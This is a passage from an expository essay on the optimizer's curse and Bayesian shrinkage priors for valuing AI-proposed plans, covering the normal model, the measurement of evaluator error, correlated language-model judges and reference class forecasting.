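# Building shrinkage priors for novel AI-generated plans

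## How a prior corrects the estimate of a chosen plan

A shrinkage prior is an assumption about how much plans of a given kind are worth and how much their worth varies. The analyst chooses it before seeing the estimate for a particular plan, then uses it to pull a high estimate back towards what such plans usually deliver. Several companies that run thousands of online experiments already lower the estimated effects of their winning experiments in this way.

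An AI system proposes many plans, and an evaluator, which may be a person, another model or a formal procedure, scores each one. Someone picks the plan with the highest score and then has to judge what it is really worth. A plan's true value, μ, is what it would be worth if someone carried it out, compared with a stated alternative such as doing nothing. The estimate, V, is the value the evaluator assigns before the plan is carried out. The evaluation error is V − μ.

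Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company Slingshot AI had AI agents study the conversations of its mental-health chatbot, Ash, and write new versions of the chatbot's standing instructions. In each of eight rounds, one to three candidates that had passed clinical review went to real users alongside the current version for about 48 hours. The company then adopted the safe candidate with the largest measured gain in next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day, and kept the old version if no candidate beat it. The winners' measured gains, chained together, come to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues corrected the gains with a shrinkage prior and got 13.2%.

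### The optimizer's curse

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared, although nobody had measured anything dishonestly. This happened because choosing the option with the highest estimate produces an overestimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The evaluator's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1. Each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. But the chooser takes the highest estimate, which is too low only when all three are, one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, even though the chosen option has a true value of zero. This average overstatement is proportional to the error SD, so it would be 170 for an evaluator with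 an error SD of 200. It also grows with the number of candidates.

Neither the equal values nor the normal errors are essential, as a short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, makes clear. Call the chosen plan c and the truly best plan b. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second holds because c has the higher estimate. The right-hand side is the error on the best plan. Which plan is best depends only on the true values, not on errors in the estimates, so its error averages zero. The error on the chosen plan therefore averages zero or more.

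How much more depends on how far apart the true values lie. Smith and Winkler placed three true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the error SD at 1. The figures below come from their 2007 correction, because a simulation mistake made the table in their 2006 article wrong.

| Gap Δ between true values | Overestimate printed in 2006 | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
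| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A moderate gap between the options does not come close to eliminating the problem, although the old figures, which still circulate in sources such as Ben-Haim's 2019 notes, suggest that it does. With a gap of one error SD, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average, more than twice the printed figure. The best option nearly always wins on merit only when the true values lie several error SDs apart, and its estimate is then about as likely to be too low as too high.

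An inflated forecast is a different fault from a bad choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that a chooser can decide well and still expect too much. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be one who misjudged the price. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, quantify the distinction. Suppose the chosen plan has an estimate of 10 and a true value of 6, while the best available plan is worth 8. The estimate is 4 above the chosen plan's true value and 2 above the best plan's. The chooser has also lost 2 by taking the wrong plan, a loss called regret. The overstatement of the chosen plan always equals the sum of the other two figures. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found no correction that did best on every measure, and the uncorrected averages were hard to beat for keeping regret low. However, their basic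 set-up gives every option the same error variance. A correction can improve the choice when the evaluator knows some plans much better than others, as is usually the case with novel plans.

The curse can be large even when the evaluator looks good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 articles from *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the gain. All but two computed the gain from a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decision. To see the effect of this, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of refugee resettlement, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual method estimated gains of around 60%. An AI that searches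 for plans and scores them with the same internal model would be in the same position as those 35 articles.

### The normal model

A correction needs two assumptions, one about plans and one about the evaluator:

μ ~ N(m, τ²)

V = μ + e, with e ~ N(0, σ²)

The first line is the prior, which says that true values follow a normal distribution. Its mean m is the true value of a typical plan, and its standard deviation τ measures how much true values differ between plans. The second line is the error model, in which the estimate equals the true value plus an error e. The error averages zero, has standard deviation σ and is unrelated to the true value. Each plan can have its own σ.

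Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the true value once the estimate is in hand. It is proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of V given μ:

p(μ | V) ∝ exp[−(μ − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)² / 2σ²]

Multiply out the squares and keep the terms that contain μ. The exponent becomes

−½ (1/τ² + 1/σ²) μ² + (m/τ² + V/σ²) μ

An exponent that is quadratic in μ, with a negative leading term, belongs to a normal distribution, and the mean of that distribution lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

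posterior mean = (m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Multiplying top and bottom by τ²σ² puts it in the form that people use:

posterior mean = m + α(V − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The posterior mean is the corrected estimate, and α is the weight it gives to the evaluator's original estimate. Estimates vary across plans partly because the plans differ (variance τ²) and partly because the evaluator errs (variance σ²). The weight α is the share of the total variance that comes from the plans, τ² / (τ² + σ²). This equals 1 / (1 + (σ/τ)²), so α depends only on the ratio of σ to τ. It is one half when the evaluator's errors are as large as the real differences between plans, and one fifth when they are twice as large. The plan's true value is still uncertain after the correction, with a standard deviation of σ√α.

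In the chatbot case, Zhu and colleagues put m at a gain of 1.02% and τ at 1.88%, against an average σ of 3.05%. The winner of the first round had a measured gain of 5.91%, but its σ was 5.00%, so it got a weight of 0.12 and a corrected gain of 1.63%. The winner of the fifth round had a slightly lower measured gain, 5.12%, but its σ was only 2.43%. This gave it a weight of 0.37 and a corrected gain of 2.56%, so it was the better bet.

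### Why being chosen calls for no second deduction

If the prior and the error model are right, shrinking the chosen plan's estimate already corrects for the plan having been selected. Subtracting more because the plan won would correct for selection twice.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the argument in a few lines. A planner computes the posterior mean of every plan from the full list of estimates, then chooses a plan by any rule that uses only that list. Given the list, the choice is fixed, so the average true value of the chosen plan is, by definition, its posterior mean. This holds for every list, so it also holds on average over all lists, and the expected disappointment is zero. Choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean also yields at least as much true value, on average, as choosing by raw estimate, because for every list it picks a plan whose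 posterior mean is at least as high.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) explained the remedy to general readers, and a commenter there pointed to the key passage in Smith and Winkler's article. Raw estimates are unbiased for someone who knows the true values and asks where the estimates will fall. But someone choosing a plan knows the estimates and asks about the true values, and for that question only the corrected estimates are unbiased.

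Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, shows the same thing by simulation. Senn generated ten drug treatments in each of 1,000 runs, drawing true values with variance 1 and errors with variance 4, which makes α one fifth. Senn then picked one treatment at random from each run in one half, and the treatment with the highest observed value from each run in the other half. The slope of true value on observed value was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Winners have higher observed values, but among treatments with an observed value of 5, winners and random picks have the same average true value, 1.

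The correction assumes that the prior is the distribution from which the plans' true values come, and that the error model describes the errors the evaluator actually makes. If either assumption is wrong, the corrected estimate of the winner may not be right on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses the case of an extremely wide prior to show why the prior must match the real spread of true values. With such a prior, the weight α is close to 1, so the correction nearly disappears and the analyst again believes the highest raw estimate. This avoids the curse only if true values really are that widely scattered, because errors then hardly ever decide which plan wins. If plans actually differ little, an analyst who adopts a wide prior out of modesty gets almost the full curse back.

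Senn's later essay *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013) plots samples from a normal prior against the prior's own curve. Samples of 10 and 100 resembled the curve poorly, and even 1,000 gave only a fair fit. Someone who writes down a normal prior with a definite mean and SD is therefore claiming more knowledge than it may seem, as much as a record of thousands of true values (not estimates) would give. Nobody has such a record for AI-generated plans of a new kind. The statistician Philip Dawid, whose 1994 paper Senn was discussing, warned in a comment on the essay that picking a quantity because it came out best can greatly increase the prior's influence on the answer.

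The formula also treats plans as separate draws from a population whose mean the analyst knows. But plans that an AI produces in one batch may be variations on one idea, as drug candidates often derive from one lead compound. If the whole batch may be better or worse than usual, the other plans' estimates help estimate the winner's true value. Senn (2008) works through a case where the top observed value is 3, the others average 1, and the simple formula gives 2. With a hundred treatments in the batch, Senn's extended formula gives anything from about 1.0 to about 2.2, depending only on how much of the prior variance is common to the whole batch. The extended formula still makes no extra deduction for having won, but it has to use all the estimates in the batch.

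Evaluators most often break the condition by selecting among scores before anyone records them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two practices at technology companies. A team that tests many different product changes and launches the ones that pass a threshold needs no adjustment beyond the prior, but a team that repeatedly tests a single change and estimates its effect from the tests that passed needs a further adjustment. The same applies to a language model that scores one plan ten times and reports the best score, because the error in that score no longer averages zero and the formula above doesn't account for the other nine scores.

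There is some evidence that the plain correction helps outside simulations. Mudd and colleagues at Meta used 167 experiments that the company had repeated on new users. The raw estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths on average, and estimates corrected with a normal prior differed by 1.121, about 12% less. A variant that shrinks extreme results less reduced the average difference to 1.012, which suggests that real effects had fatter tails than a normal prior allows. However, these experiments tested small changes to mature products, with a long history of similar experiments to learn from.

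### A familiar plan and a novel one

In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI proposes two plans, and an evaluator scores both against doing nothing, in any suitable unit. The prior for both has mean 0 and SD 100, so a typical plan does no better than doing nothing, and a plan worth 200 would be a rare success. The evaluator's error has an SD of 50 for the familiar plan, which resembles many that people have tried, and 200 for the novel plan, which resembles nothing on record.

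| | Familiar plan | Novel plan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate V | 250 | 600 |
| Error SD σ | 50 | 200 |
| Weight α | 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8 | 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.2 |
| Corrected value | 0.8 × 250 = 200 | 0.2 × 600 = 120 |
| Remaining SD | 45 | 89 |

After the correction, the familiar plan is worth more in expectation, even though the novel plan scored more than twice as high. The novel plan would have needed an estimate of 1,000 to match the familiar plan's expected value. If the two errors are independent, there is still about a 21% chance that the novel plan is better.

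A plain-English introduction published in February 2026, which Gelman recommends, simulates the curse with the same spreads but with charitable programmes instead of AI plans. True effects, in lives saved per million dollars, had mean 0 and SD 100. With thirty programmes and an error SD of 50 for each, the top estimate was too high by about 50 lives in the median run, roughly a quarter of the programme's true effect. In the next version, half of the programmes were speculative, with true effects from the same distribution but an error SD of 200.

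Choosing by raw estimate now led to a speculative programme in 93% of 10,000 runs, and about 70% of the choices between the two types were wrong. Ignoring the speculative programmes and taking the best-scoring grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives, as the normal model predicts. Within a group of plans that share one σ, the average true value of the top scorer is proportional to τ√α, which comes to 89 for the grounded programmes and 45 for the speculative ones. Applying the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 led to a grounded programme in 90% of runs and to the right choice in 75%. This rule saved more lives on average than any of the others, including the one that always ignored speculative programmes.

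The simulation drew its true effects from the same prior that the correction used, so its result was almost guaranteed. It confirms the algebra and shows how much the correction matters, but it doesn't establish whether novel plans deserve a weight of 0.2. That weight assumes that novel plans vary no more in true value than familiar ones, which may be false. If τ were 200 for novel plans, the weight on the estimate of 600 would be 0.5 and the corrected value would be 300, well above that of the familiar plan.

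### The two unknowns

Ben-Haim briefly presents the Bayesian remedy in his lecture notes, asks where the distributions are supposed to come from, and then turns to a method that doesn't need them. Commenters on Muehlhauser's article raised the same objection in 2011. In the normal model, the difficulty is mostly in setting τ and σ. The prior mean m also matters, but its effect is easy to see when the estimate gets little weight, because the corrected value is then close to m.

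Slingshot AI could estimate both σ and τ because it tested its candidates on people, in rounds that took two days. The amount of user data behind each candidate determined its σ, and the results from nineteen candidates gave a rough τ. This method doesn't work for a plan that would take years or that nobody dares to try on a small scale.

Learning σ requires comparing estimates with outcomes, and a new kind of plan has no outcomes yet. The evaluator's record on familiar plans is a poor substitute because the evaluator had precedents for those. Errors on novel plans may also be correlated. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop one oil field, whose estimates all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. A shared error like this has little effect on which plan is chosen, so the optimizer's curse is weaker, but every estimate can still be far too high.

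Learning τ requires knowing the true values of comparable plans, and it is unclear which plans are comparable to one that resembles nothing on record. The spread of the AI's own scores is not enough to determine τ, because it reflects both real differences between plans and evaluator error. Suppose the estimates for a large pool of novel plans have an SD of 224. The true values could have an SD of 100 and the evaluator's errors an SD of 200, or the reverse. An estimate of 600 should shrink to 120 in the first case and to 480 in the second.

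## Measuring how wrong the evaluator is

An analyst can measure an evaluator's error only if the estimate and the outcome measure the same quantity. Suppose an AI proposes a job-placement programme and the evaluator gives it a value of 600. That could mean 600 more people in work after 90 days, or after five years. The comparison could be with no programme or with the one it would replace, and the evaluator may or may not have subtracted people who lose a job because someone else got it. Two evaluators who interpret the question differently can disagree by hundreds without either making an error. The analyst should therefore write down the unit, the time horizon, the alternative and whether harms count before comparing estimates with outcomes.

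The easiest outcome to measure is often a stand-in for the one that matters. Bastani and colleagues explain that American resettlement agencies often record whether refugees have work after 90 days because few other signs of their welfare are easy to track. An evaluator could predict 90-day employment perfectly and still misjudge how good a placement is for the refugee. If 90-day employment stands in for long-run welfare, σ should also include the mismatch between the two.

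It is easy to overlook the alternative that a plan is compared with. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of AI experiments, each measuring how much a change improved a system over a fixed reference version. One reference version already used Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. A simple statistical method that predicts from the results of similar past changes forecast that a variant of Muon would improve this version by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a language model predicts text), because similar changes had mostly helped other systems. In the experiment, the variant made it worse by 0.036. The past results were real, but they were measured against different reference versions.

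The error in a score out of ten can't be measured until someone states which outcome a 7 stands for. *Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models used as judges often score on shifted scales even when they rank ideas in much the same order.

### Three parts of the error

Once the question is fixed, the k-th evaluation of plan i can be written as

V_ik = μ_i + b + d_i + n_ik

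Here b is the error shared by every plan of the kind. The term d_i is specific to plan i and recurs whenever the same sort of evaluator looks at that plan again. The term n_ik is noise, which differs from one evaluation to the next. If the three are uncorrelated, their variances add up to σ². Averaging K evaluations of one plan divides the noise variance by K and leaves the other two variances unchanged.

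| Part of the error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, n | A model gives a different score when run again | Repeated evaluations of the same plan |
| Shared error, b | The evaluator ignores delays in every plan | The average error over plans with known outcomes |
| Error peculiar to one plan, d | The evaluator overrates one supplier's capacity | The spread of errors over plans with known outcomes, after subtracting the noise |

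Noise is by far the easiest of the three to measure, since it requires no outcomes, but measuring noise alone does not give σ.

### What agreement between judges measures

Suppose five language models score a plan at 580, 590, 600, 610 and 620. The average is 600, the SD is 16 and the standard error of the average is 7. With the prior used earlier (mean 0, SD 100), an analyst who enters 7 as σ gets a weight of 0.995 and a corrected value of 597. But the plan's true value may be 200, in which case every score is 380 to 420 too high, and the analyst can't tell this from the five scores. An analyst who knew that such judges err by about 200 would enter 200 as σ and get 120.

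Comparing judges' scores with one another can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because it cancels out. In recent tests, judges shared much of their error. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) 400 pairs of responses and had each model pick the better one. The models agreed with the trusted answers 92% of the time on average. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for each pair's difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models.

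If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.4. Adding more of the same kind can never bring the figure above 1/ρ, which is 1.8.

The same correlation would have a large effect on numerical scores. If each of the five judges had an error SD of 200, their average would have an error SD of 89 if the errors were independent and 161 if their correlation were 0.56. With that correlation, the estimate of 600 would shrink to 167 instead of 333. Even the average of an unlimited number of such judges would have an error SD of 150.

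Unanimous agreement among AI judges is also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

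Making the panel more varied has limited benefit. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The weaker models made more mistakes, though different ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared mistakes from a small set of examples with trusted answers.

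### Scoring plans whose outcomes are hidden

The better method tests the evaluator on whole plans that people have already carried out. The analyst removes every trace of the results from the plans, has the evaluator score them, and compares the scores with what happened.

In an invented example with ten such plans, the evaluator's errors average +60 with an SD of 120, and repeated scores of a single plan have an SD of 50. The best guess at the shared error is +60, so the analyst subtracts 60 from every new estimate. The error specific to each plan has an SD of √(120² − 50²), or about 109. After the subtraction, one evaluation of a new plan has a σ of about 120, and repeating the evaluation cannot reduce that below about 109.

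Ten plans give only a rough estimate of the SD of the errors. If the errors are normal, its 95% interval runs from 83 to 219, so with τ at 100, the weight on a new estimate could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.59. Forty plans would narrow that range to between 0.30 and 0.51, and would halve the standard error of the estimated shared error from 38 to 19.

Such a test would overstate the shared error if it used only plans that somebody carried out because this evaluator had scored them highly, since the optimizer's curse inflates those scores. Outcomes that a language model may have seen in its training data can also spoil the test. To avoid this, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions based on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025, later than the training data of the models it tested. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and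 GPT-5.2, predicted between 14% and 26% of the results correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and the models how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings. An analyst who wanted a separate σ for each plan could have set it from the experts' ratings, but the models' ratings would have been useless for this. These models are now old, and a newer one would need its own test.

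Some tests have the evaluator choose between two ideas instead of scoring each. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on known benchmark results raised a small model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. Such tests are useful for ranking plans, but an error shared by all plans cancels out in each comparison. An evaluator could therefore choose correctly every time and still overvalue every plan by 400.

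### Language models as judges of research proposals

There is now direct evidence that language models lean towards approving research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It kept papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed closely about soundness, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results, and a second check compared the extracted claims with the original. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 with high soundness and 458 with low.

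Twelve models judged whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. On average, they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. The models varied widely on the unsound proposals, with GPT-5.4 approving 35% and LLaMA-3.3-70B approving 98%.

Approval is therefore only weak evidence that a proposal is sound. In this collection, 58% of all proposals are sound, compared with about 63% of those the average model approves.

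Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The approval rate fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. The gap between the two rates was 17.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 with the strict one. So the strict prompt mostly moved the approval threshold, much as subtracting a constant from every score would, and didn't make the average model better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one. Analysts therefore can't assume that an evaluator's error measured with one prompt will hold for another.

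The conference reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so their scores may reflect flaws that weren't visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions approved 77% of that year's unsound proposals, compared with 74% over all years, so prior exposure to the submissions doesn't explain the leniency either.

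The models' judgments do depend on the content of the proposals. When the researchers replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approvals dropped from 77% to 1%. But the models miss subtler flaws, and giving them more literature doesn't fix this. A system that looks up related papers before scoring still approved about two thirds of the unsound proposals at the strictest threshold Ho and colleagues tried.

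The study covers one field and treats soundness as a yes-or-no question, so it yields no σ in units of value. It is still a reason to expect a positive shared error when a language model scores research plans with an ordinary prompt. AI-written ideas also score lower after people carry them out, which suggests the same kind of error.

### Known plans are ordinary plans

Tests with hidden outcomes use plans that somebody has already carried out, so the σ they yield may be too small for a novel plan. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how an evaluator's error changes as plans become less like the cases it knows. They had Claude Opus 5 predict the effects of changes to AI systems, with and without records of earlier experiments. For one small language model, 320 records from the same set-up cut the average absolute error from 0.029 to 0.020 bits per byte. In a separate test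 on five set-ups, Claude predicted results for each one using records from only the other four. These records cut the average error from 0.0131 to 0.0122, about 7%, though the error grew in one set-up. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains rose from 0.63 to 0.73, so records from neighbouring set-ups improved the ranking of plans more clearly than the estimates of their gains. All five set-ups involved training small language models of the same broad type.

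An analyst can copy this design by withholding a whole family of plans from the evaluator, then measuring its error on that family. If the errors are normal and average zero, σ is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. If the error grows as the withheld families become less like the rest, σ should be larger still for a truly novel plan, although this kind of test can't measure how much larger.

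A small average error may also hide larger errors among the best options. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, on the speed of a running model, Claude Opus 5 with records had an average error of 1.34 tokens per second, against 13.18 for the simple method based on similar changes. Yet when each picked three of sixteen changes, Claude's best pick fell short of the best available change by 2.53 on average, and the simple method's best pick fell short by 1.62.

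### Accurate models that promise illusory gains

In their February 2026 paper on the winner's curse, Bastani and colleagues surveyed articles, 53 of which computed gains from a model. Of these, 25 defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, 19 its stability and seven its calibration. Others trained a second model on separate data to evaluate the decision. Bastani and colleagues use two small mathematical examples to show that none of these defences is enough.

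In the first, someone chooses a dose t between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a maximum y at dose t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at dose 1. The data are unlimited and free of noise, and cover every dose equally. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, which turns out to have the slope

(1 + t₀)y / 2

A rising line is highest at dose 1, so the model recommends dose 1 and predicts a benefit of (1 + t₀)y / 2, but the real benefit at that dose is zero.

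With the peak at t₀ = 0.99 and the maximum at 100, the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 where the true benefit is zero. Yet its mean squared error over all doses is only 33, a typical error of 5.8, and it accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit. A routine calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem either, because for the top tenth of doses the model predicts 94.5 on average and the true average is 90.9. Only a check confined to the top hundredth would reveal it, with a prediction of 99 against a true average of 50.

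Shrinkage doesn't fix the analyst's estimate here. The true benefits have a mean of 50 and an SD of 29. The error SD (σ), measured over all doses, is 5.8, so the weight is 0.96 and the corrected estimate is 98. The formula fails because the error at the chosen dose is 17 times the typical error. A second model trained on fresh data wouldn't help, because with unlimited data it would fit the same line.

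Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop after the peak is artificial. They argue that real problems make up for this by having many more dimensions, and so many more regions where a model can be wrong without hurting its average accuracy.

In the second example, the model can represent the truth, so its error can't be blamed on wrongly choosing a straight line. People differ in one characteristic x, and each person's outcome is bx whether they go to city A or city B. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data barely distinguish an effect of x in both cities from an effect in B only. Regularisation, a standard technique that shrinks a model's coefficients to keep it stable, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. The fitted model is accurate for B but predicts bx/2 for anyone in A. For people with negative x, that looks better than bx, so the model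 recommends sending them to A. It predicts an average gain of about 0.2b, but the real gain is zero. Models trained on separate samples split the effect in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The proof assumes that city A becomes rarer in the data as the sample grows.

The refugee simulation shows the same thing at a realistic scale. Bastani and colleagues generated 33,000 refugees and 43 cities, and made each refugee's chance of finding work the average of a personal figure and a city figure. Because every city is full, reassigning refugees changes who is likely to find work but not the expected number who do. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in the original refugee study, gave the illusory gain of around 60%, and two other types gave moderate ones. Evaluating with models retrained on resampled data still left large false gains for two of the three types. It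 removed most of the false gain for the third, but did not do so reliably in other set-ups.

The simulation doesn't show that the real refugee algorithms fail. One way to test them without a predictive model is to look only at refugees who happened to go to the city the algorithm would have picked, giving more weight to those who were less likely to go there. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the American data, both alone and combined with a model. The estimated gains were similar in size throughout and statistically significant in most cases.

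That check relies on past cases in which someone, by chance, did what the plan recommends, and a novel plan has no such cases. An AI that searches a large space for the plan with the highest predicted value is also likely to choose one for which its evaluator has the least data. A σ taken from the evaluator's general record is therefore best treated as a minimum.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal mathematics is the opposite case. A small program can check that every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Suppose the program accepts one wrong proof in a million. If only 1% of the proofs that an AI submits are correct, a proof that passes is correct with a probability of about 99.99%. If only 0.1% are correct, the probability is still 99.9%. In the normal model, this corresponds to a σ near zero and a weight near 1, so the prior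 hardly matters. By contrast, if only 1% of proposals were sound, approval by the average SoundnessBench model would raise the probability of soundness to only about 1.2%.

Even here, it matters exactly what the number refers to. The program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The check also doesn't show that the theorem is worth having.

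*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, finds that AI is strongest where something external can check its output, and much weaker on open-ended research that calls for judgement. Most plans are open-ended in this way. A proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is correct, whereas the result of a public-health plan depends on suppliers, officials and patients whose behaviour isn't in the text. Running the plan is the only complete check. That can be practical, as with the experiments that Wang and colleagues collected, which took about 65 hours of processor time each, but it rarely is for a plan that takes years or could do serious harm.

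Many plans have a part that a program can check, so the analyst can apply σ only to the rest. If an AI proposes delivery routes for a vaccine and proves that no shorter set of routes exists, the length of the routes needs no shrinkage. The predicted number of people vaccinated still needs it, because the proof doesn't cover whether the roads will be open or people will come.

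## Priors from the record of human projects

The evaluator's errors determine σ, but the correction also needs m and τ: how much comparable plans have been worth on average, and how widely their worth has varied. For ordinary projects, forecasters can look these up in the record of past cases. This is reference class forecasting, and it goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*. One of their examples is an editor who has to predict the sales of a novel. The procedure has five steps:

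1. Choose a reference class, such as recent novels of the same type.
2. Find the average sales in the class and how widely sales vary.
3. Predict the new book's sales by judgement.
4. Assess how well such judgements have predicted sales before.
5. Move the prediction towards the class average, and move it further the worse the judgements have been.

Step 5 shrinks the editor's estimate toward the class average. If the editor's impressions have not correlated with sales, the best forecast for every book is the class average, however good the manuscript seems. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this procedure but had not tested it systematically.

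### Road budgets in Hong Kong and Britain

Lovallo and Kahneman restated the procedure for business planners in 2003, in an article that *The outside view* quotes. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, introduced it to public works. Britain made it compulsory for major projects in 2003, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, as Flyvbjerg recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

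Planners usually apply reference class forecasting to costs. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, compared early estimates for large road projects with the final costs, after removing inflation and contingency allowances. Half of the projects cost at least 13% more than the estimate, and a fifth cost at least 44% more. A planner who accepts an even chance of exceeding the budget should therefore add 13%, and one who accepts a 20% chance should add 44%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked these figures by leaving out each of 18 projects in turn and recalculating the two additions from the other 17. The smaller addition would have covered the cost of 9 projects and the larger one 14, close to the intended half and four-fifths. This shows that the road projects were similar enough to use some to predict the costs of others, but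 the check didn't test the method on other kinds of projects.

The best measured results come from Britain. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 transport projects approved after 2003 with an official review of 50 earlier public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Of the later projects, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners used another method, only 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70%. The British comparison is rough, because the earlier review wasn't limited to transport and Park's sample leaves out cancelled projects. Bigger budgets are also harder to exceed, even if forecasts don't improve.

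Even so, the method seems to have removed most of the average error, though it did not make individual projects predictable. The later British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and their overruns had a standard deviation of 40%.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies in *Reference class forecasting* and found mixed, though mostly positive, results elsewhere. One of these studies, on 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Sponsors can also game the method by submitting a low estimate, knowing that someone will raise it.

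### Errors and values are different records

A cost overrun is the gap between a forecast and an outcome, so a collection of overruns is a record of evaluation errors. It gives the average error and σ for the people who made those forecasts, but not m or τ, which describe what the projects were worth.

The SD of overruns is easy to confuse with τ because Kahneman and Tversky recommend predicting the percentage overrun instead of the cost when a product is so new that nobody can find similar ones. This makes a reference class easier to find, since projects in unrelated technologies may still share the causes of unrealistic planning. But an analyst who puts the SD of overruns into the formula as τ has made a mistake.

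An analyst who has both estimates and true values for past plans can estimate the weight directly, because in the normal model a straight line fitted to true values against estimates has a slope of α. Few records contain true values, but some come closer than cost data do. The British government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* covers benefits as well as costs. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compares forecasts with measured effects across 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive. An evaluator with that record would need to subtract the shared error from the estimates and still give them a weight well above zero.

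### How often tested ideas work

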